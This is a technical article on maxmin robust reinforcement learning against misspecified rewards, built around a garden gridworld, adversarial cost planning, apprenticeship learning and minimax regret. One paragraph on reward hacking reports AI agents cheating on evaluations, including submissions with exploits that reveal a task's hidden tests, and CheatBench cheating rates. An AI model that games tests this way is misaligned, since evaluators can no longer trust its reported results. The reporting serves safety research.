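# Maxmin Robust Reinforcement Learning Against Misspecified Rewards

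## Reward functions that leave something out

Maxmin robust reinforcement learning is a method for choosing an artificial agent's behaviour when its designers are unsure they have specified the right objective. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function, which assigns these rewards, is usually fixed. A maxmin agent instead uses a set of reward functions consistent with the available information, and chooses the behaviour with the highest worst-case reward across the set.

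Researchers were planning against adversaries of this sort by 2003. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed applying the idea to AI safety, using an expert's behaviour to determine which reward functions stay in the set. The proposal is motivated by the worry that a designer's reward function covers only the things she thought of, while the environment also contains things she didn't.

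### Six squares of garden

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state.

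Six squares are enough to show all of it:

| Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| road (start) | grass | goal |
| road | road | goal |

The agent starts at the top left and moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. The episode ends when it reaches either goal square. The two policies that matter are cutting across the grass, which takes two moves, and going down and following the road, which takes three.

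Discounting makes later rewards count for less. A reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in this example. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) interpret γ as the probability that the task does not end at a given step, so 0.9 would mean a one-in-ten chance that the task ends at each step.

A short list of features φ(s) describes each square s. Here the list has three numbers, for road, grass and goal. The number for the square's type is 1 and the others are 0. A linear reward R(s) = w · φ(s) multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the designer picks weights of −0.1 for road (to discourage dawdling), −0.5 for grass (to protect her lawn) and 1 for the goal.

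The feature expectations of a policy, written μ, are the expected discounted totals of each feature along the way. On the road route the agent stands on road at steps 0, 1 and 2, which gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 units of road, and it reaches the goal at step 3, which gives 0.9³ = 0.729 units of goal. The policy's value is then w · μ = (−0.1 × 2.71) + (1 × 0.729) = 0.458. The same sum for both routes:

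| Route | Road | Grass | Goal | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along the road | 2.71 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.458 |
| Across the grass | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.26 |

So the agent takes the road, as the designer hoped. μ depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so anyone who doubts the weights can compute the policy's value under different ones without running the agent again. The maxmin method relies heavily on this.

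A finer-grained count sits underneath μ. The occupancy measure x(s, a) records how often, with discounting, a policy visits state s and takes action a there. For the road route it is 1 for "start, go down", 0.9 for "bottom left, go right", 0.81 for "bottom middle, go right", and 0.729 for the goal. These numbers have to balance like water in pipes:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \Pr(s_0 = s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a')$$

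The visits to a square equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted inflow from other squares (for the bottom middle square, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the visits produced by some policy. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, use this standard fact to write the search for the best policy as a linear program, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. Summing φ(s), weighted by the occupancy measure, gives μ.

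### The flower bed

Suppose the agent moves to a neighbour's garden with the same layout, except that the middle square of the top row is a flower bed. The designer never considered flower beds. The feature list now has a fourth entry, which needs its own weight, and if nobody supplies one, the software will in effect use zero.

Setting the flower weight u to zero implies that trampling the bed does less than 0.28 units of harm, even if the designer meant to express no opinion. The short route collects 1 unit of road, 0.9 of flowers and 0.81 of goal, so its value is 0.71 + 0.9u, against 0.458 for the road. The agent therefore walks through the flowers for any u above −0.28, including zero. A weight of zero also ranks flowers above road, since every road square has a reward of −0.1, and makes the flower bed the best ground in the garden apart from the goal. Removing the road penalty would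 not change the agent's choice, because the short route reaches the goal one step earlier and discounting alone favours it by 0.81 to 0.729.

If the garden's owner would set u to −1, the crossing is worth −0.19 to her, but the agent calculates its value as 0.71.

In standard terms, the true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants, here the one with u = −1, and the agent does not know it. The proxy reward is the one she wrote down (or that some system learned), here the one with u = 0. A proxy reward is misspecified when pursuing it leads to behaviour the designer does not want. A negative side effect is harm done through an aspect of the environment that the reward function left out.

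Mechergui and Sreedharan describe what a person wants as a set of limits on occupancy, such as "zero visits to the flower bed". They define a reward function as misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it breaks at least one of these limits. By this definition, a reward function with the same weights can be misspecified in one garden but not in another.

They also object to the idea of a "true reward". Suppose a supervisor wants an agent to reach a safe end state by pressing one of two switches, but she mistakes each switch for the other. They argue that any reward that looks right to her sends the agent to the unsafe state, and any reward that works looks wrong to her. This would be a problem for a method that searches among candidate true rewards. But the example seems to require rewards that attach to actions. If rewards attach to states, as they do in the garden, a reward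 of 1 for the safe state looks right to her and also works. A weaker objection still holds, because people choose weights by imagining what the agent will do with them, and a wrong picture of the environment can lead them to choose badly.

### The problem as posed in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) put the side-effect problem on the research agenda in roughly this form. They defined accidents as cases in which a designer intends one thing and the system does something else that is harmful, and they sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. Sometimes the fault is in the learning process, as when an agent does damage while it is still trying things out, which they treat as the separate problem of safe exploration. With side effects the fault is in the objective itself, so the harm follows "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite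 data". In the garden, more training would only make the agent more reliable at finding the short cut.

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. Amodei and colleagues describe a reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment as implicitly indifferent to all the others, and point out that an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. Saving one step in a garden is such an advantage. They also give a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average rather than random. The present state of the world may already reflect what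 people like, so a careless change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

Amodei and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues both relate this difficulty to the frame problem of classical AI, which is how to state everything that an action does *not* change. A reward designer similarly has to state everything that the agent should not change. According to Krakovna and colleagues, designers usually patch the reward function each time the agent misbehaves, which is tedious and does not address harms that no one has foreseen or observed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test environment for this problem, modelled on the box-pushing game Sokoban, that rewards the agent only for reaching the goal.

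Reward hacking is a related failure in which the reward function covers the matter in question but has an easy solution that defeats its purpose, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its camera. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates new AI models, detected cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same test harness. The cheating included submissions that carried exploits to reveal a task's hidden tests. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in assignments for nine current agents and measured overall cheating rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

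Most of the remedies that Amodei and colleagues considered in 2016 try to measure the agent's impact and penalise it. If the penalty depends on the distance between the present state and the starting state, the agent will resist every change, including the ones that people make. The penalty can instead compare the present state with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, but "nothing" then has to be defined. An agent that suddenly stops acting while it carries a heavy box is not being passive in any useful sense. The choice of measure matters too, since a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the program represents it. One common variant gives the agent extra reward for being able to return to the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues object that this does not distinguish breaking an egg for an omelette from setting fire to the kitchen,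 because neither is reversible.

Another suggestion on the 2016 list addresses the reward rather than impact. The agent is uncertain about its reward function and has a prior probability distribution under which random changes are more likely to be bad than good. Maxmin learning also treats the reward function as uncertain, but it requires only a set of possible reward functions, not a probability for each one.

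### Playing against the worst reward

The agent should choose the policy whose value is highest under whichever reward, among all those consistent with what it knows, makes that value lowest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w \in W}\ w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

The consistent reward set W contains all the weight vectors that fit the agent's knowledge. That knowledge may come from an expert's behaviour or from a stated inequality such as "grass is worse than road". A policy that attains the maximum is a maxmin policy.

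Suppose that the agent in the neighbour's garden knows the weights for road, grass and goal, but knows only that the flower weight u lies between −1 and 1. The crossing gives −0.19 in the worst case, u = −1. The road never touches the flowers, so it gives 0.458 whatever u is, and the maxmin policy takes the road. If flowers turn out to be worth zero, the road gives 0.252 less than the crossing would have. This loss is due entirely to how low the set W allows u to be. If the agent had known that u was at least −0.2, the crossing would have guaranteed 0.53, and the maxmin policy would have gone through the flower bed.

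So far a designer could get the same behaviour without an adversary by setting every unknown weight to −1. The adversary becomes useful when no single reward function is the worst one for every policy. For example, an agent might have to choose between a left route and a right route that each cross a different unfamiliar terrain, where exactly one terrain is harmful and a route scores 1 over harmless ground and 0 over harmful ground. This is a zero-sum game in which the agent picks the route, the adversary picks which terrain is harmful, and one player's gain is the other's loss. A pure strategy, which always picks the same route, guarantees the agent only 0. A mixed strategy chooses at random, and an agent that picks its route by tossing a fair coin averages one half wherever the harm lies, though it still crosses harmful ground half the time. If the adversary also chooses by tossing a fair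 coin, no policy can average more than one half. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes that in any zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, the highest average score one player can guarantee equals the lowest average to which the other can limit that player.

The theorem applies to rewards and policies because the payoff w · μ is linear in both. A policy that tosses a coin between two routes has the average of their feature expectations. Likewise, an adversary who tosses a coin between two reward functions has in effect chosen one reward function with averaged weights. In the example, this averaged reward makes each terrain half as harmful, and the best value any policy can reach under it is one half, the same as the maxmin value. However, a policy can be optimal for the averaged reward without being a maxmin policy. For example, always going left also scores one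 half under the averaged reward, but its worst-case value is zero.

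## 2003–2008: Planning against an adversary who sets the reward

In an early version of this game, a robot crosses a building while an opponent tries to keep it on camera. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) gave the robot a map, a starting point and a goal. The opponent places sensors that the robot cannot detect. The robot knows what a sensor can see from any position, so it can work out what each path would cost under each placement, but it does not know which placement the opponent chose. McMahan and colleagues looked for the policy with the lowest expected cost under the worst placement. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so this is the maxmin problem written in costs.

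### Why the robot tosses a coin

Suppose there are two routes, and the opponent can put a single sensor either in the hall or on the stairs:

| | Sensor in hall | Sensor on stairs | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route A | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Route B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A with probability 1/3, otherwise B | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the robot must choose a single route, it should take B, which never costs more than 4. If it instead takes A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected cost is 4 − 3p when the sensor is in the hall and 2 + 3p when the sensor is on the stairs. Both equal 3 at p = 1/3, so an opponent who knows p but does not see which route the robot draws gains nothing by preferring one placement. The opponent can also keep the robot's expected cost from falling below 3 by choosing each placement half the time, because both routes then cost 3 on average.

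Flipping a coin helps here, as it did with the two unfamiliar terrains, because each route has a different worst case. With a single known cost function, the robot would gain nothing from the coin, since a Markov decision process with a fixed cost function always has a deterministic optimal policy.

The 3, however, is an average over the robot's own coin toss. If the sensor is at the stairs, the robot incurs a penalty of 5 a third of the time, which is worse than the 4 it could have guaranteed. The results average out over hundreds of nights, but if the 5 stands for breaking something irreplaceable, the average may not matter, because the object can break only once.

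Raising the cost of the bad outcome makes the robot less likely to risk it, but no finite cost brings that probability to zero. If route A costs C when the sensor is on the stairs, the best probability of taking A is 2/(C + 1). At C = 50, the robot still takes A about 4% of the time, which lowers its worst-case average cost from 4 to 3.88. An owner who prefers a certain cost of 4 needs a rule that is not based on expected cost.

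### From two routes to a building

In the full problem, the table has a row for every deterministic policy and a column for every cost vector, which lists the cost that one sensor placement assigns to each state and action. The smallest grid that McMahan and colleagues used had 54 by 45 squares, with 16 directions of movement from each. That allows up to 16 to the power 2,430 deterministic policies, a number with more than 2,900 digits, so the table is too large to write out.

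They avoided the table by working with visitation frequencies f(s, a), which are the occupancy measure without discounting. The cost of a policy under cost vector c is f · c, and every way of mixing deterministic policies corresponds to some f. So the robot can search over f directly:

$$\min_{z,\,f}\ z \quad \text{subject to}\quad f \cdot c_j \le z \ \text{ for } j = 1,\dots,k, \qquad f \text{ balances}, \qquad f \ge 0$$

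Here z is an upper bound on the cost under each of the k cost vectors, and the linear program minimizes it over all policies. The small grid needs 38,880 frequencies, one for each square and direction. In each state, the robot then chooses an action with probability proportional to its frequency.

McMahan and colleagues used their method to plan for robots playing laser tag among overturned tables and boxes in Carnegie Mellon University's Rangos Hall. The opponent could put one sensor in any of four locations, facing any of eight directions, which gave 32 possible placements. Moving one square in a compass direction cost 1, and each square the sensor observed added 10 to 20, depending on its distance from the sensor. The robot's best strategy was a random mixture of paths to three goals. The opponent's best strategy put probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11 on four placements and almost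 none on the other 28.

### The oracle algorithms

A general-purpose solver handles this linear program in polynomial time but, in practice, slowly. Finding the cheapest path under one fixed cost vector is much easier, and standard shortest-path methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm do it fast. McMahan and colleagues call any such solver an oracle. An average of several cost vectors is itself a cost vector, so the same solver also finds the best reply to an opponent who randomises. Their single-oracle algorithm exploits this:

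1. Start with an arbitrary mix of cost vectors, such as equal shares, and an empty list of policies.
2. Average the cost vectors according to the mix and find the cheapest policy for that average. If the policy is already on the list, stop. Otherwise add it.
3. Solve a small linear program for the mix of cost vectors that is worst for a robot restricted to the listed policies, and go back to step 2.

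When the algorithm stops, the small program also gives the probability with which the robot should use each listed policy. In every round, the cost found in step 2 is a lower bound on the value of the game, because no policy can do better against the adversary's current mix. The worst case in step 3 is an upper bound, because the robot can guarantee a cost no higher than that by mixing the listed policies. A user can therefore stop early and know how large the remaining error might be.

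Even storing the cost vectors becomes a problem when the opponent has many options. Two sensors and 100 possible locations, for example, give 4,950 placements. The double-oracle algorithm therefore keeps a short list of strategies for each side. In every round it solves the game restricted to the two lists, finds each side's best reply in the full game, and adds those replies to the lists. It stops when neither side can do better with a strategy outside its list.

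In the two-route example, suppose the robot's list starts with route A and the opponent's with the hall. The robot's best reply to a sensor in the hall is A, at a cost of 1, and the opponent's best reply to A is the stairs, at a cost of 5. The answer therefore lies between 1 and 5, and the stairs are added to the opponent's list. In the next round the opponent plays the stairs. The robot's best reply is B, at a cost of 2, which narrows the range to between 2 and 5, and B is added to the robot's list. Both lists are now complete, so the restricted game gives the one-third mixture, and both bounds equal 3.

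In a real building most policies never make the list, since nobody needs to consider a path that wanders in circles. McMahan and colleagues measured how much time this saves over CPLEX, a commercial solver, working on the whole linear program at once:

| Grid | Placements | Whole program | Double oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s |
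| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 s |

The ratio reaches 476 on the 135-by-113 grid, but CPLEX was running short of memory on the larger problems. The two small-grid problems, with ratios of about 30 and 12, make a fairer comparison, although the oracle times still leave out the overhead of calling CPLEX for the small programs. McMahan and colleagues' claim of "at least an order of magnitude" seems about right. The double-oracle version was also faster than the single-oracle version on every problem, most clearly where the opponent had many placements.

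The double-oracle algorithm has been used in game-playing AI ever since. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, mention successes in StarCraft and a version of the board game Stratego, and note that tens or hundreds of rounds are often enough even in enormous games. They also prove that the algorithm can be very slow. In one of their games, two players each name a number. The higher number scores one point, or two if it wins by exactly one. The best reply is never more than one above the highest number so far, so the highest number in the players' lists rises by at most one per round. The players write their numbers in binary, which lets a game with roughly k states contain 2ᵏ numbers, and the algorithm needs on the order of 2ᵏ rounds. Both players in that game have exponentially many strategies, whereas the opponent in the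 laser-tag experiments never had more than 328, and the algorithm finished those experiments in 14 to 47 rounds.

### Three judges

McMahan and colleagues also describe a version of the game without an opponent. Several robots compete at an industrial welding task, and each of three human judges can eliminate a robot from the competition. One judge cares about speed, another about power consumption, and the third about precision. Each judge's preferences become a cost vector, and the same algorithm finds the policy whose lowest score from any judge is as high as possible.

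The "adversary" here is a set of criteria, so planning this way doesn't require believing that the world is hostile. A designer who has several candidate reward functions and doesn't know which is true is in the same position as a robot facing the three judges. The problem with the coin toss also applies. A robot that chooses at random between fast, sloppy welding and slow, precise welding may get a decent average score from every judge, but a judge who watches a single weld sees only one or the other and can reject the robot for it.

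### What the robot cannot learn on the way

All of this relies on what McMahan and colleagues call their "most limiting assumption", that the robot never learns, while it is acting, which cost vector is in force. It may observe the cost of moving or of bumping into a wall, but not the cost of being on camera. So it cannot plan to check whether a corridor is being watched and then choose a path accordingly.

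Without the assumption, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The true cost vector is a hidden state, the costs that the robot incurs are evidence about it, and the best action depends on everything the robot has observed so far. Zhang and Sandholm note that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The version without observations can be solved in polynomial time.

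McMahan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (2006), proposes a compromise in which the designer picks a few states where an observation would be most useful, such as a corner that the robot could peek around. The size of the resulting game is exponential in the number of these states but only polynomial in the total number of states. The robot can also replan whenever it happens to learn something, though McMahan offers no guarantee about the quality of the result.

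The assumption is harmless when the robot cannot observe the cost, or when it observes the cost too late to act on it, as when a robot loses the game the moment it spots the sensor. An agent with a misspecified reward is often in one of these situations. For example, it cannot tell by sensing a flower bed whether the owner minds trampling, and by the time she objects, the flowers are already crushed. But the assumption also rules out the agent asking her beforehand.

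McMahan also worries in the thesis that a strict worst-case analysis can let an extremely unlikely event determine the whole plan. He suggests using probabilities wherever good ones exist and letting the adversary control only the rest. He also tried a repeated version of the sensor game, using a method now called follow-the-perturbed-leader.

### An adversary who weighs the features

The sensor problem has a natural list of cost vectors, one for each place a camera might go. Most tasks have no such list of rewards. Work on apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns a task by watching an expert, provided another way to describe the possible rewards. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the true reward is a linear combination of known features with unknown weights.

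They did not need to recover the weights. In each round of their loop, as restated in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025), the algorithm looks for the weights that maximize the expert's smallest lead over all earlier policies, then finds a new policy that does well under those weights. The output is a mixture of policies whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the expert's, so its value is within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most one. The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents apprenticeship learning as matching the expert's feature expectations.

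The drawback is that the bound works in both directions. An apprentice that matches a bad driver's feature expectations is also a bad driver. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), changed the goal to beating the expert in the worst case:

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \big[\,w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E\,\big], \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

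μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations, and ψ is a mixed policy, which picks one deterministic policy at random at the start and then follows it throughout. The adversary chooses weights that are non-negative and sum to one. It does best to put all the weight on the feature where the agent compares worst with the expert, so v* is the largest lead over the expert that the agent can secure on every feature at once.

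This lead is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the adversary commits to its weights first. The agent could then pick the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. The lead is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature.

The agent can improve on the expert because the weights cannot be negative. This restriction assumes that the designer has the sign of every feature right, so that more of a feature is never worse. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) describes both methods within one framework, in which the weights come from a ball for Abbeel and Ng and from this restricted set for Syed and Schapire. Because the ball contains the negative of every weight vector in it, the adversary can make any difference from the expert a loss, so the agent does best by matching the expert exactly.

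Syed and Schapire advise entering a feature twice, once as it is and once negated, when the designer doesn't know whether it is good or bad. One such feature is enough to bring v* to zero. Suppose nobody knows whether flowers are good or bad to walk on. If the agent visits them more often than the expert did, the adversary puts all the weight on the negated copy, and if it visits them less often, on the original. If the designer enters every feature twice in this way, the agent goes back to mimicking the expert.

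### Multiplicative weights

Syed and Schapire's algorithm adapts a method that Freund and Schapire had developed for playing very large matrix games. For k features it runs for T rounds:

1. Give each of the k features a weight of 1.
2. Scale the weights so that they sum to one, and find the best policy for the resulting reward function with any ordinary planner.
3. Compute that policy's feature expectations and compare them with the expert's.
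4. Multiply each feature's weight by β raised to the power G, where β is a number slightly below 1 and G, which runs from 0 to 1, is higher the better the policy compares with the expert on that feature. Go back to step 2.
5. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

Features on which the agent is doing well lose weight fastest, so the next reward function emphasises its weak points. The resulting policy satisfies

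$$V(\psi) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^* - \varepsilon$$

with high probability, provided that the agent has seen enough of the expert's behaviour. With exact planning and no other approximation errors, it is enough to run

$$T \ge \frac{81 \ln k}{2\,\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)^2}$$

rounds. For three features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, on a scale where values run from −10 to 10, that comes to about 4,450 rounds. Three hundred features would need about 23,100, so a hundredfold increase in features costs roughly five times the work. Syed and Schapire compared this ln k growth with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's method. The comparison is now slightly less lopsided, since *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) gives a later bound for Abbeel and Ng's method that grows as k. Syed and Schapire claimed no advantage in the number of demonstrations required.

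Syed and Schapire tested their method and Abbeel and Ng's on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert always drove at top speed and ignored collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced this behavior exactly, while Syed and Schapire's kept the speed but reduced collisions to 0.5 per second. Another expert drove slowly, aimed at other cars and left the road whenever it could. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this expert too, but the agent trained with Syed and Schapire's method drove at medium speed and never hit a car or left the road.

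These results are better than the guarantee requires, at least for the fast expert. No policy can exceed top speed, so v* is zero and the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the expert. The drop in collisions must come from the algorithm itself, which always keeps some weight on every feature and so finds improvements that the guarantee does not require.

### Without an expert

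Setting μ_E to zero removes the expert from the game. The agent then maximises its value under the worst-case weights, and the guarantee becomes V(ψ) ≥ v* − ε, where v* is now the highest worst-case value that any policy can reach. This pure maxmin policy predates the 2018 proposal by eleven years, although Huang and colleagues argue that their problem differs from apprenticeship learning. On the simulated highway, an agent following the policy drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

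As Syed and Schapire say, this policy is the best for the worst-case reward, but other policies tie with it. The collision and off-road features each give 1/2 per step for good behaviour, and the speed feature gives 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for slow, medium or fast driving. A slow car that hit nothing and stayed on the road would therefore score 1/2 on all three features, and a medium-speed car that did the same would have the same minimum. This tie depends on the designer's choice of units. If the speed feature had given 1/4, 1/2 and 1, slow driving would have been worse in the worst case.

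Worst-case weights also offer no protection against a feature missing from the list, so the designer has to list every relevant feature, even if she doesn't know what it is worth. Syed and Schapire account for missing features with a representation error, which is the largest gap at any state between the true reward and the best available combination of features. The tolerance ε must be at least 2/(1 − γ) times that gap. In the neighbour's garden, if flowers are worth −1 to the owner and there is no flower feature, the gap is at least 1. With γ = 0.9, ε is then at least 20, which is the full range of possible values, so the guarantee is empty.

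The final policy is again a lottery, this time over T policies. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one of those policies must satisfy the guarantee by itself, since they cannot all be below their own average, but which one depends on the true weights. In the camera example, route A has a cost below 3 if the sensor is in the hall, and route B does if the sensor is on the stairs, so the robot would need to know where the sensor is to pick the right route.

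*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) returned to the 2003 approach and wrote the apprenticeship game as a linear program. In the experiments, an off-the-shelf solver was up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods. The method also produced a stationary policy, which chooses its action at random in each state, instead of a mixed policy, which draws one policy at the start and follows it. Syed and colleagues showed how to convert any mixed policy into a stationary one with the same chance of visiting any given state.

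## 2009–2018: Worst-case regret, and asking questions to narrow the reward

A maxmin agent looks only at the lowest value each policy could have, which can lead to odd choices. Suppose that two reward functions fit everything the agent knows, and that it has two policies:

| | First reward | Second reward | Lowest value | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
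| Policy B | 9 | 100 | 9 | 1 |

The maxmin policy is A, because 10 is more than 9. If the second reward turns out to be the true one, the agent has given up 90 to insure itself against losing 1. The last column shows regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy for the reward that turns out to be true. B's regret never exceeds 1, so an agent that wants its largest regret to be small should choose B. (If it may toss coins, it should take A about once in 91 tries, which brings the largest expected regret down to 0.99.)

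Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied this rule, called minimax regret, to planning problems whose reward is not fully specified. They credit the rule to Leonard Savage, who suggested it in the 1950s without endorsing it. In their version, the reward for each state and action is an unknown number, and linear inequalities limit what the numbers can be. The inequalities may come from bounds a user states, her answers to questions, or her behaviour. The rewards that satisfy all of them form the consistent reward set ℛ.

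With V_r(π) for the value of policy π under reward r, the definition has three steps:

$$\begin{aligned} PR(\pi,\pi') &= \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \big[V_r(\pi') - V_r(\pi)\big] \\ MR(\pi) &= \max_{\pi'}\ PR(\pi,\pi') \\ MMR &= \min_{\pi}\ MR(\pi) \end{aligned}$$

The pairwise regret PR is the largest margin by which a particular rival policy π′ could beat π, and the maximum regret MR is the largest such margin over all rivals. The agent picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is δ, no other policy can beat the agent's by more than δ, whichever reward in ℛ is true.

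Regan and Boutilier object that maxmin produces conservative policies. They find regret more intuitive because it penalises a policy under a reward only if some other policy would have done better under that same reward. Maxmin compares A's value under one reward with B's value under another, and that comparison can be meaningless. Adding a constant to the reward at every step of an endless task does not change how the reward ranks policies, so an expert's behaviour cannot reveal the constant. But if the constant adds 100 to each value in the first column of the table, the lowest values become 10 for A and 100 for B, and the maxmin agent switches to B, while the regrets stay the same. Regret still depends on the scale of each reward function, since doubling all the numbers in a column doubles the regrets there.

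### Missed gains and harm

In the neighbour's garden example, minimax regret gives a worse answer than maxmin. The flower weight u lies between −1 and 1, the road is worth 0.458 whatever u is, and the short cut through the flower bed is worth 0.71 + 0.9u. The short cut's largest regret is 0.648, when u is −1, and the road's is 1.152, when u is 1. A minimax-regret agent that must pick one route therefore takes the short cut, and one that can randomize takes it 64% of the time.

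Regret weighs a missed gain the same as an equal amount of damage. A lower limit on value protects against damage, which the owner of a flower bed presumably wants. Maxmin also looks good here because the road has a known value and is harmless under every candidate reward. Policy A in the table has a known value too, but choosing it means giving up as much as 90 in value for protection worth 1.

The maxmin choice between the routes depends only on the lower limit for u, while the minimax-regret choice also depends on the upper limit. With the lower limit at −1, the minimax-regret choice of a single route changes from the road to the flowers once the upper limit passes 0.44. Under minimax regret, a designer who raises the upper limit because the owner might love having her flowers trampled therefore makes the trampling more likely.

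The case for regret seems strongest when the agent's options are all more or less harmless and the main risk is that the agent will be useless. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, repeat the criticism that planning for the worst case can produce policies that do poorly in most possible cases. They add that the problem gets worse when the planner assumes that every unknown quantity takes its worst value at once.

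### A harder computation

In the maxmin problem, once the agent has fixed its policy, the adversary only has to find the reward that minimizes a linear expression, which a linear program does quickly. In the regret problem, the adversary picks both a reward and a rival policy that does well under it. The rival's value is the product of two unknowns, its occupancy measure and the reward, so the problem is no longer linear, and ordinary hill-climbing can get stuck at an answer that is only locally the worst. Xu and Mannor (2009) proved in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that computing the minimax-regret strategy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time.

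Regan and Boutilier's exact method works like the oracle algorithms for the sensor game, except that each entry on its list pairs a reward with the best policy for that reward. In each round, a linear program finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the list. A second step finds the reward and rival policy that maximize this policy's regret, and adds the pair to the list if that regret is higher than the linear program's value.

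The list usually stays short, but the second step needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, and the running time grows quickly with the number of states. Regan and Boutilier judged the exact method feasible only for small problems. When they let these variables take fractional values, the computation was far faster and the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%.

Dynamic programming, which solves a planning problem one step at a time, would be faster still. But it lets the adversary choose a new reward at every step, and a real user's preferences don't change from step to step. Rigter and colleagues offer a compromise in which the adversary may change the costs and transition probabilities only every n steps. A larger n brings the calculated regret closer to the true regret but takes longer to compute.

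Listing the possible rivals in advance also makes the second step easier. The adversary only needs to consider nondominated policies, which are those that are optimal for at least one reward in ℛ. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) found that a small subset of these policies is often enough for a very close approximation. The paper's algorithm, πWitness, finds nondominated policies by solving linear programs. Each policy it finds adds a constraint to these programs, so the algorithm slows down as the list grows.

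Oh and Kim (2011) removed this slowdown in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* by dividing the space of possible rewards into regions that each have one optimal policy. In the garden, this space is a line from u = −1 to u = 1, with a border at −0.28, where the better route changes. With more unknown rewards, the space has more dimensions, and flat borders separate the regions. The algorithm starts from any reward, finds the optimal policy, works out the borders of its region, and uses a small linear program to find a reward just across each border. It repeats this in each new region until it has visited them all. The time per region doesn't depend on how many regions it has already found.

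There can still be a lot of regions, up to the number of deterministic policies. Oh and Kim therefore also tried an approximate version, which draws random straight lines across the map and collects the policies whose regions each line crosses. The times below are averages for getting within 5% of the exact minimax regret, on random problems with five actions:

| States | Unknown reward dimensions | Nondominated policies | Random lines | πWitness |
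| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 | 30.5 | 0.3 s | 2.5 s |
| 32 | 3 | 716.4 | 3.25 s | 108.9 s |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252.2 | 22.0 s | 356.8 s |
| 64 | 4 | 10,696.8 | 26.1 s | 243.1 s |

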